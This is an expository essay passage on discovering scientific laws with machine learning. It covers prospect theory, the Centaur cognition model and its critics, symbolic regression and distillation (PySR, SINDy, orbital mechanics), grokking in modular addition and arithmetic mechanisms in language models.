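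He also offered a reason for it. The harmful berries cover some range of colours, and the eater doesn't know how wide it is. If the range has width s and the first berry is equally likely to lie anywhere in it, a second berry at distance d falls inside with probability 1 − d/s, or 0 if d is larger than s. The eater has to average this probability over all possible widths. If each width has a probability density of k²s·e^(−ks), the average is exactly e^(−kd), and many other assumptions about the widths give a similar result.

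Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes choices between gambles. In their 1992 version, the subjective value of winning or losing an amount x is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains and v(x) = −2.25·(−x)^0.88 for losses

Winning $100 is worth 57.5 on this scale and losing $100 is worth −129.5, so the theory predicts that people will refuse to bet $100 on a fair coin. If both outcomes get equal weight, the win has to reach about $250 before the bet becomes attractive. The theory also replaces probabilities with weights. A 1% chance of winning counts as about 5.5%, which would explain why people buy lottery tickets.

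Neither law is as general as Newton's. The gravitational constant is the same for an apple and for Jupiter, but 0.88 and 2.25 are median estimates from 25 graduate students, and other people and other gambles give different numbers. Shepard's k changes with the stimuli, and a bell-shaped curve often fits better when the stimuli are hard to tell apart. Researchers also have to infer the psychological distances from people's responses. Cognitive laws are roughly like Kepler's third law, which holds for Jupiter's moons with a different constant than for the planets. The form of cognitive laws carries over to new cases, but nobody has a deeper theory that predicts their constants.

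They also cover much less. Prospect theory does not address how people learn, plan or explore.

### Nearly 10,000 gambles

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, tested the effects of loosening the assumptions of such theories. They collected people's choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset.

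The simplest theory is that people prefer the gamble with the higher average payoff, Σ x·p, where x is each possible payoff and p its probability. Expected utility theory replaces each payoff with a subjective value u(x). Prospect theory also replaces each probability with a weight π(p), so a gamble is worth

V = Σ u(x)·π(p)

Earlier theorists chose formulas for u and π by hand. Peterson and colleagues kept the weighted sum but had neural networks learn the two functions. The learned u flattened as amounts grew and differed between gains and losses, as Kahneman and Tversky had proposed. The learned π overweighted small probabilities much less than in earlier studies, partly because these gambles were more varied.

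The researchers then dropped the weighted sum and let a network value each gamble in any way, as long as the value did not depend on the other gamble. This improved the predictions more than the step from expected utility to prospect theory had. Finally, they dropped that condition too, which produced the largest improvement yet. How people value a gamble therefore depends on the alternative. The table shows how often each model favoured the same gamble as most people did.

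| Model | What it assumes | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned u | Weighted sum with true probabilities | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, learned u and π | Weighted sum with subjective probabilities | 82.33% |
| Unconstrained network | Nothing about how people value gambles | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | Two versions each of u and π, chosen by context | 84.15% |

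Peterson and colleagues built the last model by looking at where the unconstrained network and prospect theory differed most. Prospect theory did badly when every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other, and when people chose between a likely loss and a very uncertain gamble. The new model has two utility functions u, one that treats gains and losses alike and one with loss aversion. It also has two probability weighting functions π, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that exaggerates small ones. Two networks take both gambles as input and set the weights for mixing these functions. If one gamble is plainly worse, the model assigns a fixed probability that people will pick it.

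On this account, loss aversion appears in some choices and not in others. The best predictors of when it appeared were the largest and smallest payoffs on offer and how much the payoffs varied. Prospect theory was thus right about part of the domain, and Kahneman and Tversky could hardly have found where it stops holding with the few dozen problems that influential studies used.

### One model for 160 experiments

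Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to cover much more of psychology with a language model. They transcribed 160 experiments into plain text, with 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people, to make a dataset called Psych-101. They then created a model called Centaur by fine-tuning Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had seen and done so far. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones, amounting to 0.15% of the total.

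Centaur's average loss on people it had not trained on was 0.44, against 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. A loss of 0.44 means the model typically gave a probability of 64% to what the person did, and 0.56 means 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

Binz and colleagues then tried experiments outside the training set. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar treasure-hunting game with magic carpets. Another had people choose among three slot machines, when the training data included tasks with two machines or more than three, but none with exactly three. The last used logic questions, which they had deliberately left out of the training data.

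| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

With three machines, the specialised model did only slightly better than guessing, which gives a loss of 1.10, and that is poor for a supposed law of choice. Centaur generalised much better, although three is an interpolation between two and four. On the logic questions, Centaur did better than Llama but still typically gave the person's actual response a probability of only 19%.

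Centaur could also generate behaviour on its own. In a game that measures how people explore unfamiliar options, its average reward was 54.1 and people's was 52.8. Hick's law relates people's response times to their uncertainty about a choice. Centaur's uncertainty about each choice accounted for more of the variation in people's response times than the specialised models' did.

### Removing the instructions

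Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, suspected that much of Centaur's accuracy came from patterns in the sequence of choices. People often repeat or alternate their responses, so a model might predict the next one without any information about the task.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. They removed the instructions in one condition, replaced them with an order to always answer J in another, and deleted everything except the past choices in a third. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks in the first two conditions, and on two tasks in the third. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues, though it did significantly better with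 the original text in every comparison.

The false order to always press J is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems. Centaur was trained to predict what participants do, and the transcript plainly showed them not pressing J every time. A person asked to predict the next response would also have ignored the order. When the instructions were removed, a reader could still have worked out most of the task from the description of each trial's stimuli and rewards. The condition with only past choices is the most troubling, but it reflects as badly on the specialised models, which predicted worse than Centaur even though Centaur had no information about the task.

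Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader version on 27 experiments. They trained eight smaller models the same way as Centaur and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. A score of 1 means the model kept its full advantage, and 0 means it did no better than guessing.

| What the models received | Share of the advantage kept |
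|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Stimuli and feedback replaced with vague words such as "a shape" | −0.12 |
| Past choices only | −0.26 |

These models clearly used what the participants saw. The negative scores may reflect confident errors, because the models had never trained on such stripped transcripts. A model trained on past choices alone would probably beat guessing.

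Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. The model's predictions barely changed in a task where people pick the odd one out of three unrelated objects and the order carries no information. They changed a good deal in a task where each offer depends on the previous answer. A model that follows the structure of the task should produce both results.

Binz responded to some of the early criticism when Centaur appeared, telling The New York Times (2025) that it did not yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", but could serve as a benchmark for new theories. His group tested generalisation again in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). On new tasks from Psych-201, a collection 3.5 times larger than Psych-101, Centaur again predicted people better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28 standard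 deviations. This supports the claim that Centaur generalises, but it does not address what Liu and Ding found when they removed the context. Live Science asked the Centaur team about that study for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* and had received no response by publication.

### Finding a short theory with a large predictor

A psychologist who wants to improve a theory would normally look for the cases it predicts worst, but individual choices are noisy, so many of the worst errors are due to chance. In 2020 Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths proposed scientific regret minimisation, which instead compares the theory's predictions with those of a flexible network trained on a large dataset. Where the network predicts well and the theory does not, the theory has missed a pattern.

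Suppose, with invented numbers, that under one theory people compare a gamble's average payoff with a sure alternative. If the average payoff exceeds the sure alternative by D dollars, the predicted share who gamble is 1/(1 + e^(−D/10)). Ten people have answered each of four problems, and a network has trained on thousands of similar problems.

| Problem | People who gambled | Network | Theory | Amended theory |
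|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100, or a sure $40 | 5 of 10 | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| 80% chance of $50, or a sure $40 | 7 of 10 | 52% | 50% | 50% |
| Win $100 or lose $80 on a coin flip, or nothing | 6 of 10 | 35% | 73% | 35% |
| Win $60 or lose $40 on a coin flip, or nothing | 6 of 10 | 54% | 73% | 55% |

Compared with the ten people, the theory is most wrong on the first two problems, by 23 and 20 percentage points, so a researcher starting from those errors would look for a special effect of a sure gain. Compared with the network, the theory is nearly perfect on those two problems but wrong by 38 and 19 points on the other two, which both involve a possible loss. A researcher using the network therefore counts each lost dollar as 1.4 dollars. For the third problem, D becomes 50 − 1.4 × 40 = −6, and the theory predicts 35%.

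The researcher must test the amended theory on new problems. For a coin flip that wins $100 or loses $50, it predicts that 82% of people will accept, while the original theory predicted 92%. If the amended theory passes, the researcher looks for the next largest disagreement with the network. The method depends on the network being right, because a researcher can copy the network's mistakes into the theory as easily as its correct predictions.

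Binz and colleagues applied the method to a study in which people chose between two products that four experts, with accuracies from 60% to 90%, had rated as good or bad. From the data, DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more good ratings and follow the best expert only to break ties. This strategy fitted the data better than the three in the original study. On a standard measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the strategy scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

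In the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings when a more reliable expert favoured it. One participant, for example, chose a product that only the 90% and 60% experts liked over one that the 80%, 70% and 60% experts liked. Binz and colleagues replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting the ratings and following the best expert. The new theory can be stated in one sentence and scored 71.7, as good as Centaur. The study had fewer than 100 participants, far too few to train a network for this purpose alone. It was also part of Psych-101, so the task was already familiar to Centaur.

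Other researchers make the predictor itself small enough to read. The usual starting point is a learning rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972:

V becomes V + β(r − V)

V is the reward the learner expects, r is the reward that arrives and β is the learning rate. If β is 0.3 and every reward is 1, V rises from 0 to 0.3, 0.51 and 0.66. Plotting the change in V against V gives a straight line for each size of reward. In 2025 Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar trained recurrent networks with one to four units on the choices of individual people and animals in six reward-learning tasks. The networks often predicted choices better than classical models with the same number of variables. Because a one-unit network keeps a single number in memory, the researchers could draw the same plot for it and see where it departed from a straight line. Among other things, they found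 learning rates that changed with the learner's current state.

Also in 2025, Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model write and revise short programs, keeping those that best predicted the choices of people, rats and fruit flies. These programs predicted choices better than the best models scientists had written for the tasks. Oh and Gobet cite a related method, by Rmus and colleagues, whose readable programs matched or beat Centaur. So in simple learning tasks, a short program can predict much of what a very large network can.

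### Does theory help only when data are scarce?

Peterson's results are usually cited as evidence that the best model depends on the amount of data. Theories written by people outperformed neural networks when there was only as much data as earlier experiments had collected, but the networks did better with thousands of problems. The ranking of two versions of prospect theory also reversed, with the more popular version better on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones. Peterson and colleagues suggest that limited data may have kept psychological theories too simple.

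But the mixture of theories matched the unconstrained network on the full dataset and needed less data to reach that performance. A constraint is harmful at large scale only if it is false, like the assumption that people value each gamble separately. A true constraint reduces what the network has to learn from data.

*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) provides the best evidence for theory at a larger scale. Its model, CORE, has 452,608 parameters, about 150,000 times fewer than Centaur. Each of its six memory layers fades its contents, then adds a new entry based on its prediction error, much as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The fading and the learning rate depend on the current input. Binz and Schulz trained CORE from scratch on 7 million choices from 137 experiments. On new participants in the same experiments, its loss works out to 0.44 per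 choice, compared with 0.55 for a transformer of similar design and 0.65 for Centaur.

In simulated versions of the experiments, CORE reproduced 50 of 67 published effects. It reproduced all 11 effects on exploration but only 7 of 12 on language and social judgement, which often depend on knowledge that people acquire outside the laboratory. Reproducing effects is a harder test than predicting the next choice, and *Centaur: A model without a theory* had criticised Centaur's evaluation for never including tests this hard.

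The comparison somewhat favors CORE, since Binz and Schulz apparently did not retrain Centaur on the new collection, and they did not test CORE on experiments outside its training set. It is also unclear how much of CORE's advantage comes from its psychological ideas. When they removed one component at a time, going from six layers to one hurt performance by far the most, and nearly all modern networks stack layers. Storing raw inputs instead of prediction errors, which removes the most distinctively psychological idea, hurt performance the least. CORE still beat the transformer without either forgetting or prediction errors. Some of its advantage may come from a general design that suits a few million examples.

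Scale helps most with generalising to new experiments. Oh and Gobet compared models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. On familiar experiments, the models' losses after fine-tuning ranged from 0.509 to 0.537, and the researchers' copy of Centaur fell in the same range. On 18 new experiments, the losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the largest model in each family was clearly the best. Only three of the 14 models they fine-tuned did better on the new experiments than a 14-billion-parameter model with no fine-tuning.

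We should therefore judge a dataset's size by how many different experiments it covers, because a model needs that variety to learn a rule that holds across experiments. The ten million choices come from only 160 experiments, and adding more participants of the same kind brought diminishing returns. By this measure, psychology's datasets are still tiny, which leaves more room for theory than the number of choices suggests. Nobody has yet measured how performance on new experiments improves as the number of training experiments grows.

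### What an opaque model explains

Many psychologists object to Centaur even where it predicts well. Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, called prediction "a red herring" in The New York Times, because the developers had used no theory of cognition to build the model. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. The model offers no mechanism, and the same method would probably work on any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise disputes the inference that a model shares people's mental processes because it matches their behaviour. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

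The strongest of these points is the one about flexibility, which is the old complaint about epicycles. A model that could have fitted the choices of a very different creature just as well gives little reason to think that human minds work as it does. Shepard's law is easier to refute because it rules out nearly every curve. Examining CORE would not settle the matter either. Binz and Schulz say that its principles are interpretable but its computations are not, since training determines how it calculates learning rates and forgetting.

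An opaque model can still help measure how much there is to explain. If a theory of some task has a loss of 0.56 and Centaur reaches 0.44, the theory misses predictable behaviour that accounts for at least 0.12 of its loss. If both reach 0.44, the remaining loss may be due to chance. Oh and Gobet recommend using such models to estimate the best achievable prediction. They cite Kuperwajs and colleagues, who trained networks on 82.8 million moves in a game of four-in-a-row and found systematic failures in a model of human planning that nobody could have detected from the raw data.

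Such an estimate depends on how well the model was trained. Models of very different sizes reach almost the same loss on familiar experiments, which suggests that they are close to the lowest loss possible. But larger models do better on unfamiliar experiments, so a theory that matches the best of them there may still be missing a great deal.

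## Turning a trained network into an equation

Researchers used Centaur to find where a short theory of behaviour went wrong, but the better theory had to come from elsewhere. In symbolic regression, a computer writes the theory as an equation. Researchers can apply this method to raw data or to the behaviour of a trained network, and the second use is called symbolic distillation.

### Searching for a formula

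The designer chooses the building blocks, such as +, ×, √ and sine, and a way to measure complexity. Most programs store a formula as a tree and count its nodes. For example, r√r has four nodes: the multiplication, the root, and r twice.

Miles Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, presented a widely used open-source program, PySR, whose search imitates evolution. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, summarise the steps:

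1. The program writes several separate populations of random formulas.
2. It picks a few formulas from one population and compares their fitness, which combines accuracy and brevity. The fittest usually wins.
3. It copies the winner and changes the copy, for instance by turning a + into a ×, adding or deleting a node, or swapping a branch with another good formula.
4. After many such contests, it simplifies the formulas, so that x + x + x becomes 3x, and adjusts their constants to fit the data.
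5. It occasionally moves formulas between populations.

Throughout, the program keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity. Longer formulas can nearly always fit better, so it needs a rule for when to stop. PySR gives each formula on this trade-off curve a score:

score = −ln(error / error of the next simpler formula) / (number of extra nodes)

Kepler's third law shows how this works. The table gives the average error, in years, of four formulas for the period T of the six planets Kepler knew, where r is a planet's distance from the Sun as a multiple of Earth's.

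| Formula | Nodes | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = r | 1 | 4.5 | none |
| T = 3.09r | 3 | 1.95 | 0.4 |
| T = r√r | 4 | 0.002 | 6.9 |
| T = 1.0002r√r | 6 | 0.0015 | 0.1 |

The error falls about a thousandfold when the search reaches r√r, which is Kepler's law, and barely falls after that. With distances in kilometres, the law would need a constant and two more nodes, so the choice of units affects even this simple case.

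The method fails when there are many variables. M symbols can form about M^L strings of length L, or ten billion when both are ten. If the data describe 31 bodies that all attract one another, each with a mass and three coordinates, there are 124 variables. The formula for one body's acceleration has 30 terms of about ten symbols each, so there are more than 10^600 candidate strings. An evolutionary search does not try them all, but Tan and colleagues note that its running time still grows exponentially with the number of variables. When they ran the search directly on the motions of simulated particles, it failed to recover the forces.

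### Mechanics hidden in the score

In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, Schmidt and Lipson (2009) used symbolic regression to look for conservation laws. They tracked the motion of masses on springs and of single and double pendulums, and searched for quantities that stay constant as the system moves. Many worthless formulas are also constant or nearly constant, such as sin²x + cos²x, which always equals 1, and 4.56 + 1/(100 + x²), which hardly changes. Schmidt and Lipson therefore also required a formula to predict how fast one variable changes relative to another.

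The variables Schmidt and Lipson supplied influenced which law the program found. Given only a pendulum's positions, it returned the equation of a circle. Given velocities as well, it returned the energy, and with accelerations, the equation of motion. The range of motion in the data also affected the result. Fast, chaotic swings of the double pendulum led the program to conservation of angular momentum, which is nearly true when gravity is negligible. Gentle swings led it to approximations that hold only at small angles. When the researchers combined the two kinds of data, the program found the exact energy law after several hours. It always produced about ten formulas, and people chose among them.

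Schmidt and Lipson wrote that the program had worked "without any prior knowledge about physics". Hillar and Sommer (2012), in their *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, proved that the published score for systems of several variables gives every formula the same value, so it could not have guided a search. They then worked out what the program had probably used instead. For a position x, its velocity v, its acceleration a and a candidate formula f, a good score would mean that

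a·∂f/∂v = ± v·∂f/∂x

With the plus sign, f = ½mv² − V(x), kinetic minus potential energy, has ∂f/∂v = mv and ∂f/∂x = −dV/dx. Substituting these into the condition and dividing by v gives ma = −dV/dx, Newton's second law. With the minus sign, the condition follows from Hamilton's equations. For a single moving part, it requires only that f stay constant, a mild assumption. For several parts, it is stricter than conservation, because it requires each contribution to be zero, not just their sum.

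Hillar and Sommer inferred this from the published description, so they could not be certain what the program did. But if they are right, the score already contained part of the mechanics that the program appeared to discover.

### Choosing from a fixed list of terms

In *Discovering governing equations from data*, Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) replaced the open-ended search with a fixed library of candidate terms. Their method, SINDy, assumes that only a few terms matter. It fits each variable's rate of change using all the terms at once, sets every coefficient below a cutoff to zero, refits the remaining terms and repeats.

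They tested it on the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection that behaves chaotically:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The library held every product of x, y and z up to fifth order. Including a constant, that made 56 terms per equation and 168 coefficients in all, seven of which should be nonzero. SINDy identified those seven and estimated their values to within 0.03%.

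Brunton and colleagues' test of SINDy on fluid flowing past a cylinder had the same problem as the planetary orbits. Once the flow settles, it sheds whirlpools in a regular rhythm. When they included data from before the flow had settled, SINDy returned equations with terms no higher than quadratic, which is correct. When they gave it only the settled flow, it returned equations with cubic terms, which describe the regular rhythm well but misrepresent how the flow reaches it. They compare the difference between the two models to the one between Kepler and Newton.

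SINDy avoids the exponential search, but the designer must supply more of the structure. A library of candidate terms that contains only polynomials cannot express a force that falls as 1/r². *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (2019) acknowledges that the choice of library usually reflects some knowledge of the system. People also supplied the variables. Before the search began, researchers reduced the 292,500 numbers describing the simulated flow at each moment to three, one of which specialists had introduced earlier to describe how the flow settles.

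### Fitting formulas to the parts of a network

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, found a way to keep the search for a formula small even when the data have many variables. They trained a network made of parts with few inputs, then fitted a formula to each part separately.

For interacting particles, they used a graph network, which passes messages between particles much as the networks for molecules do between atoms. One small network, the message function, takes a pair of particles and computes a message, which is a list of numbers. A second network takes the sum of the messages that reach a particle, along with the particle's own properties, and predicts its acceleration. If the right formula for each function is one of a billion candidates, searching for both together means considering 10¹⁸ combinations,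 compared with two billion candidates if each is searched for separately.

Training did not specify what a message should be. But if a message has as many components as space has dimensions, each message in an accurate network must be a linear transformation of the force, such as a rotated or stretched copy, because the summed messages must determine the summed forces for every arrangement of particles. The table gives the R² for how well the true force accounted for the messages in two-dimensional simulations.

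| Force between particles | 100 components | 2 components | 100 components, with a penalty on their size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/r² | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

With 100 unrestricted components, the messages bore no readable relation to the force. The penalty pushed the network to leave most components at zero, and it worked for gravity and springs but not for charges. Where the messages were compact, symbolic regression could recover the law. For an inverse-square force in three dimensions, it returned

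message ≈ (0.021Δx − 0.077Δy)·m₂ / r³

where Δx and Δy are the distances between the particles along two axes and m₂ is the mass of the sending particle. This is an inverse-square pull measured along a tilted axis.

Cranmer and colleagues also tried the method where nobody knew the answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how dense the region around a halo is from the masses and positions of its neighbours. Their data came from a simulation with 215,854 halos. The formula they extracted was

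δ = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M), where e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆dⱼ)^C₇)

Here δ is the excess density, M is the halo's mass, and Mⱼ and dⱼ are the mass and distance of each neighbour. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one that scientists designed by hand.

They then repeated the procedure without the densest fifth of the halos, and obtained the same form of equation.

| | Error on the remaining halos | Error on the densest halos |
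|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula taken from it | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was less accurate than the network on halos like those in the training data, but much more accurate on halos unlike them. Apparently, the short formula kept the general trend and left out details that the network had fitted to the training range. This is good evidence that distillation can improve extrapolation, but weaker evidence of a new law of cosmology, because the formula has seven fitted constants and came from one simulation, and no theory yet explains its form.

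### Newton's law from thirty years of orbits

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied this method to the real solar system. They took the positions and velocities of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, from NASA's tables. They trained the network on 30 years of data at half-hour intervals, about half a million snapshots, and kept three more years for testing.

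The researchers built a good deal of mechanics into the network. It computed a force for each pair of bodies from the displacement between them, and the forces on the two bodies were equal and opposite, as Newton's third law requires. It then added up the forces on each body and divided by a number that stood for the body's mass, following his second law. They also used random rotations to teach the network rotational symmetry, and gave it distances on a logarithmic scale. They did not supply the masses, the gravitational constant or the way the force depends on distance.

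The network's predicted accelerations were off by about 0.2%, but its simulated orbits drifted from the real ones after several months. Symbolic regression then tested over 100 million formulas for the force between two bodies, and the one with the best score was

F = −G·M₁M₂·**r** / r³

where **r** is the arrow between the bodies and r its length. This is Newton's law of gravitation. It predicted the orbits better than the network it came from.

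The network's estimates of the masses had an average error of 9.1%. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the force network with the formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6%. The estimates were worst for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons, because their masses barely show in the data.

Kepler's solution could account for the orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, but it cannot account for these data, because moons circle planets that circle the Sun, and all of them pull on one another. Since the data differed, comparing Lemos's success with the transformer's failure does not isolate the effect of built-in structure. Astronomers also produce NASA's tables by fitting a gravitational model to observations, so the method recovered a law that had already shaped its data. Still, half a million snapshots of one system were enough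 to recover the law when the network was built to represent a force between two bodies.

Lemos and colleagues say they could recover the law only because of these assumptions. A supporter of scaling would want a case where a network found a short rule without any structure built in for it.

### A network that rediscovered trigonometry

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 wraps round to 7. The numbers were input as arbitrary symbols, with no indication that 8 comes after 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

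The network memorised those pairs quickly while still failing on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds a and b:

1. It turns each number into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k.
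2. It combines the points with the formulas for the sum of two angles, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.
4. It adds up these scores for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

One circle would not be enough. With k = 14 alone, the right answer scores 1, but an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer off by 8 scores only about 1.4.

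They found the rule by looking for repeating patterns with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves. It showed that the network's representation of the numbers used only six frequencies, and that the later layers used five of those. They then confirmed that the output layer uses the sines and cosines of a + b. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while removing everything else cut it by 70%. Here too the formula outperformed the network it came from, as a weighted sum of the five cosines had a lower loss.

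Nobody built trigonometry into this network, but it was trained with weight decay, which is a general bias. It did not generalise without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. The circular method needs smaller parameters than a table of memorised answers, so once the network had both, weight decay removed the table. With enough data, the network generalised without first going through a long period of memorisation. This is close to what the middle position predicts, since a weak, general bias and enough data produced a short rule.

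The task was unusually favourable, though, because it has one exact rule, no noise and a finite set of cases, and the network was trained on nearly a third of them. The rule the network learns also depends on how it is trained. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms for the same sums.

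People had to recognise a Fourier pattern to read out the rule. For multiplication modulo a prime, the same analysis gave a confusing mix of frequencies, and researchers had concluded that the network used a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had used the wrong variables. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113. For example, 81 is 3⁴ and 7 is 3⁸, so 81 × 81 gives 7. Describing each number by its exponent turns multiplication into addition, and shows that the network uses the same circular method. A formula search that had only the numbers would probably have missed this.

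### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from text, and sums are a small part of what they have to predict. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models, including two versions of Llama 3, answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in a single step. They replaced the activations of one part of the model at a time with those from a different sum and measured how much the answer changed. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer, were enough to produce correct answers.

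Most of these neurons followed a rule of thumb. One responded to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of every number in that range. Others responded when an operand fell in a certain range or matched some other pattern. Each neuron raised the probability of many wrong answers along with the right one, but more neurons did so for the right answer, 158, than for any other number. Nikankin and colleagues could sort 91% of the most important neurons into such types, and called the result a "bag of heuristics". They found it early in training as well as at the end, so it did not replace an earlier method.

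Other studies have found more order. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same addition mechanism for hours, days and months. To find the month five months after October, it would compute 10 + 5 = 15, then convert 15 to 3, or March. The mechanism uses wave-like representations of numbers, similar to those in the small network, and the paper traced part of it to 28 neurons. *Close enough?* (2026) describes research in which language models represent numbers on a helix, which records both a number's size and its position in repeating cycles. It cites one account in which long additions tend to have a digit that is off by one because noise pushes a carry over a boundary.

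These findings are compatible, because a neuron that favours answers ending in 8 is a heuristic whose activation is also a wave that repeats every ten numbers. The models seem to combine some of the right components with approximate rules for size, and training has not forced them to remove the approximations. The small network trained only on addition, under strong weight decay, until it used the exact method. Perfect addition would reduce a language model's loss only slightly, because most of that loss comes from other text. The language models studied are also much weaker than today's, and they had to answer without writing out any working.

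Tan and colleagues ran symbolic regression on the answers of a small Llama model with one billion parameters. For the product of x₀ and x₁, the formula with the best score was

x₁·(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀))

This is multiplication plus a small error term. Like the orbit transformer's formulas, the sine probably doesn't describe any real step in the model. For this task, addition and temperature conversion, the correct formula was also on the trade-off curve, but a longer one scored better each time. The search did not find the correct formula for counting the ones in a short string of digits.

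### Is simplicity just familiarity?

The Simons Foundation's announcement of Miles Cranmer's lecture *The Next Great Scientific Theory is Hiding Inside a Neural Network* describes a new way of doing science, in which scientists would train a network on data, extract what it has learned, and use that to improve their theories. Cranmer also presents Polymathic AI, a project that aims to build models of many different physical systems with technology like that behind ChatGPT.

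Distillation has recovered several known laws and produced at least one useful new formula, but in each physics case the designer had given the network parts that corresponded to parts of the theory. A network can also predict well without containing the theory, as the orbit transformer probably did.

Cranmer's second idea is about what makes a formula simple. PySR's standard measure counts nodes, so, as Tan and colleagues point out, it gives sin(sin x) and x + 2 the same complexity, though nearly everyone would call x + 2 simpler. Cranmer's explanation is that people find addition simple because it has been useful in so many problems that they have become familiar with it, not because it is simple in itself.

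One can express this idea as a code that uses fewer bits for common building blocks. A block that makes up a fraction p of all uses takes −log₂p bits. Suppose addition and variables each make up a quarter of the symbols in scientific equations, constants an eighth, and sines one in 64. Then x + 2 takes 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 bits, not counting the value of the constant, and sin(sin x) takes 6 + 6 + 2 = 14. A search that used these code lengths would treat x + 2 as 128 times as likely as sin(sin x) before seeing any data.

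Schmidt and Lipson's results give this some support. Their search for the double pendulum's energy law took 7 to 8 hours instead of 30 to 40 when they started it with terms from the laws of a single pendulum and of two masses on springs. The terms that recurred across systems were also often physically meaningful, such as squared velocities, which represent kinetic energy.

The history of astronomy is a harder test of Cranmer's account. A measure of simplicity learned from astronomy up to 1600 would have treated circles as simple, and so would have favoured another epicycle over Kepler's ellipse. Familiar ideas are those that have been useful so far, but usefulness in Cranmer's sense must include problems that nobody has yet solved, which past science cannot fully cover. So his account explains well why people find some formulas natural, but gives only a partial reason to believe that those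 formulas are true.

A model trained on all of science could plausibly acquire this familiarity through scale. Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-3's preference for short formulas grew with the model's size. If the training data are papers and textbooks, however, the model gets its familiarity from the people who wrote them, and Sutton's doubt about whether language models illustrate his lesson applies here too. Training on measurements and simulations from many fields would be a cleaner test, because the model would have to discover for itself which ideas recur. The evidence so far is discouraging. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* found that pretraining helped on some systems and hurt on others, which is not what one would expect from models that had learned a common set of building blocks.

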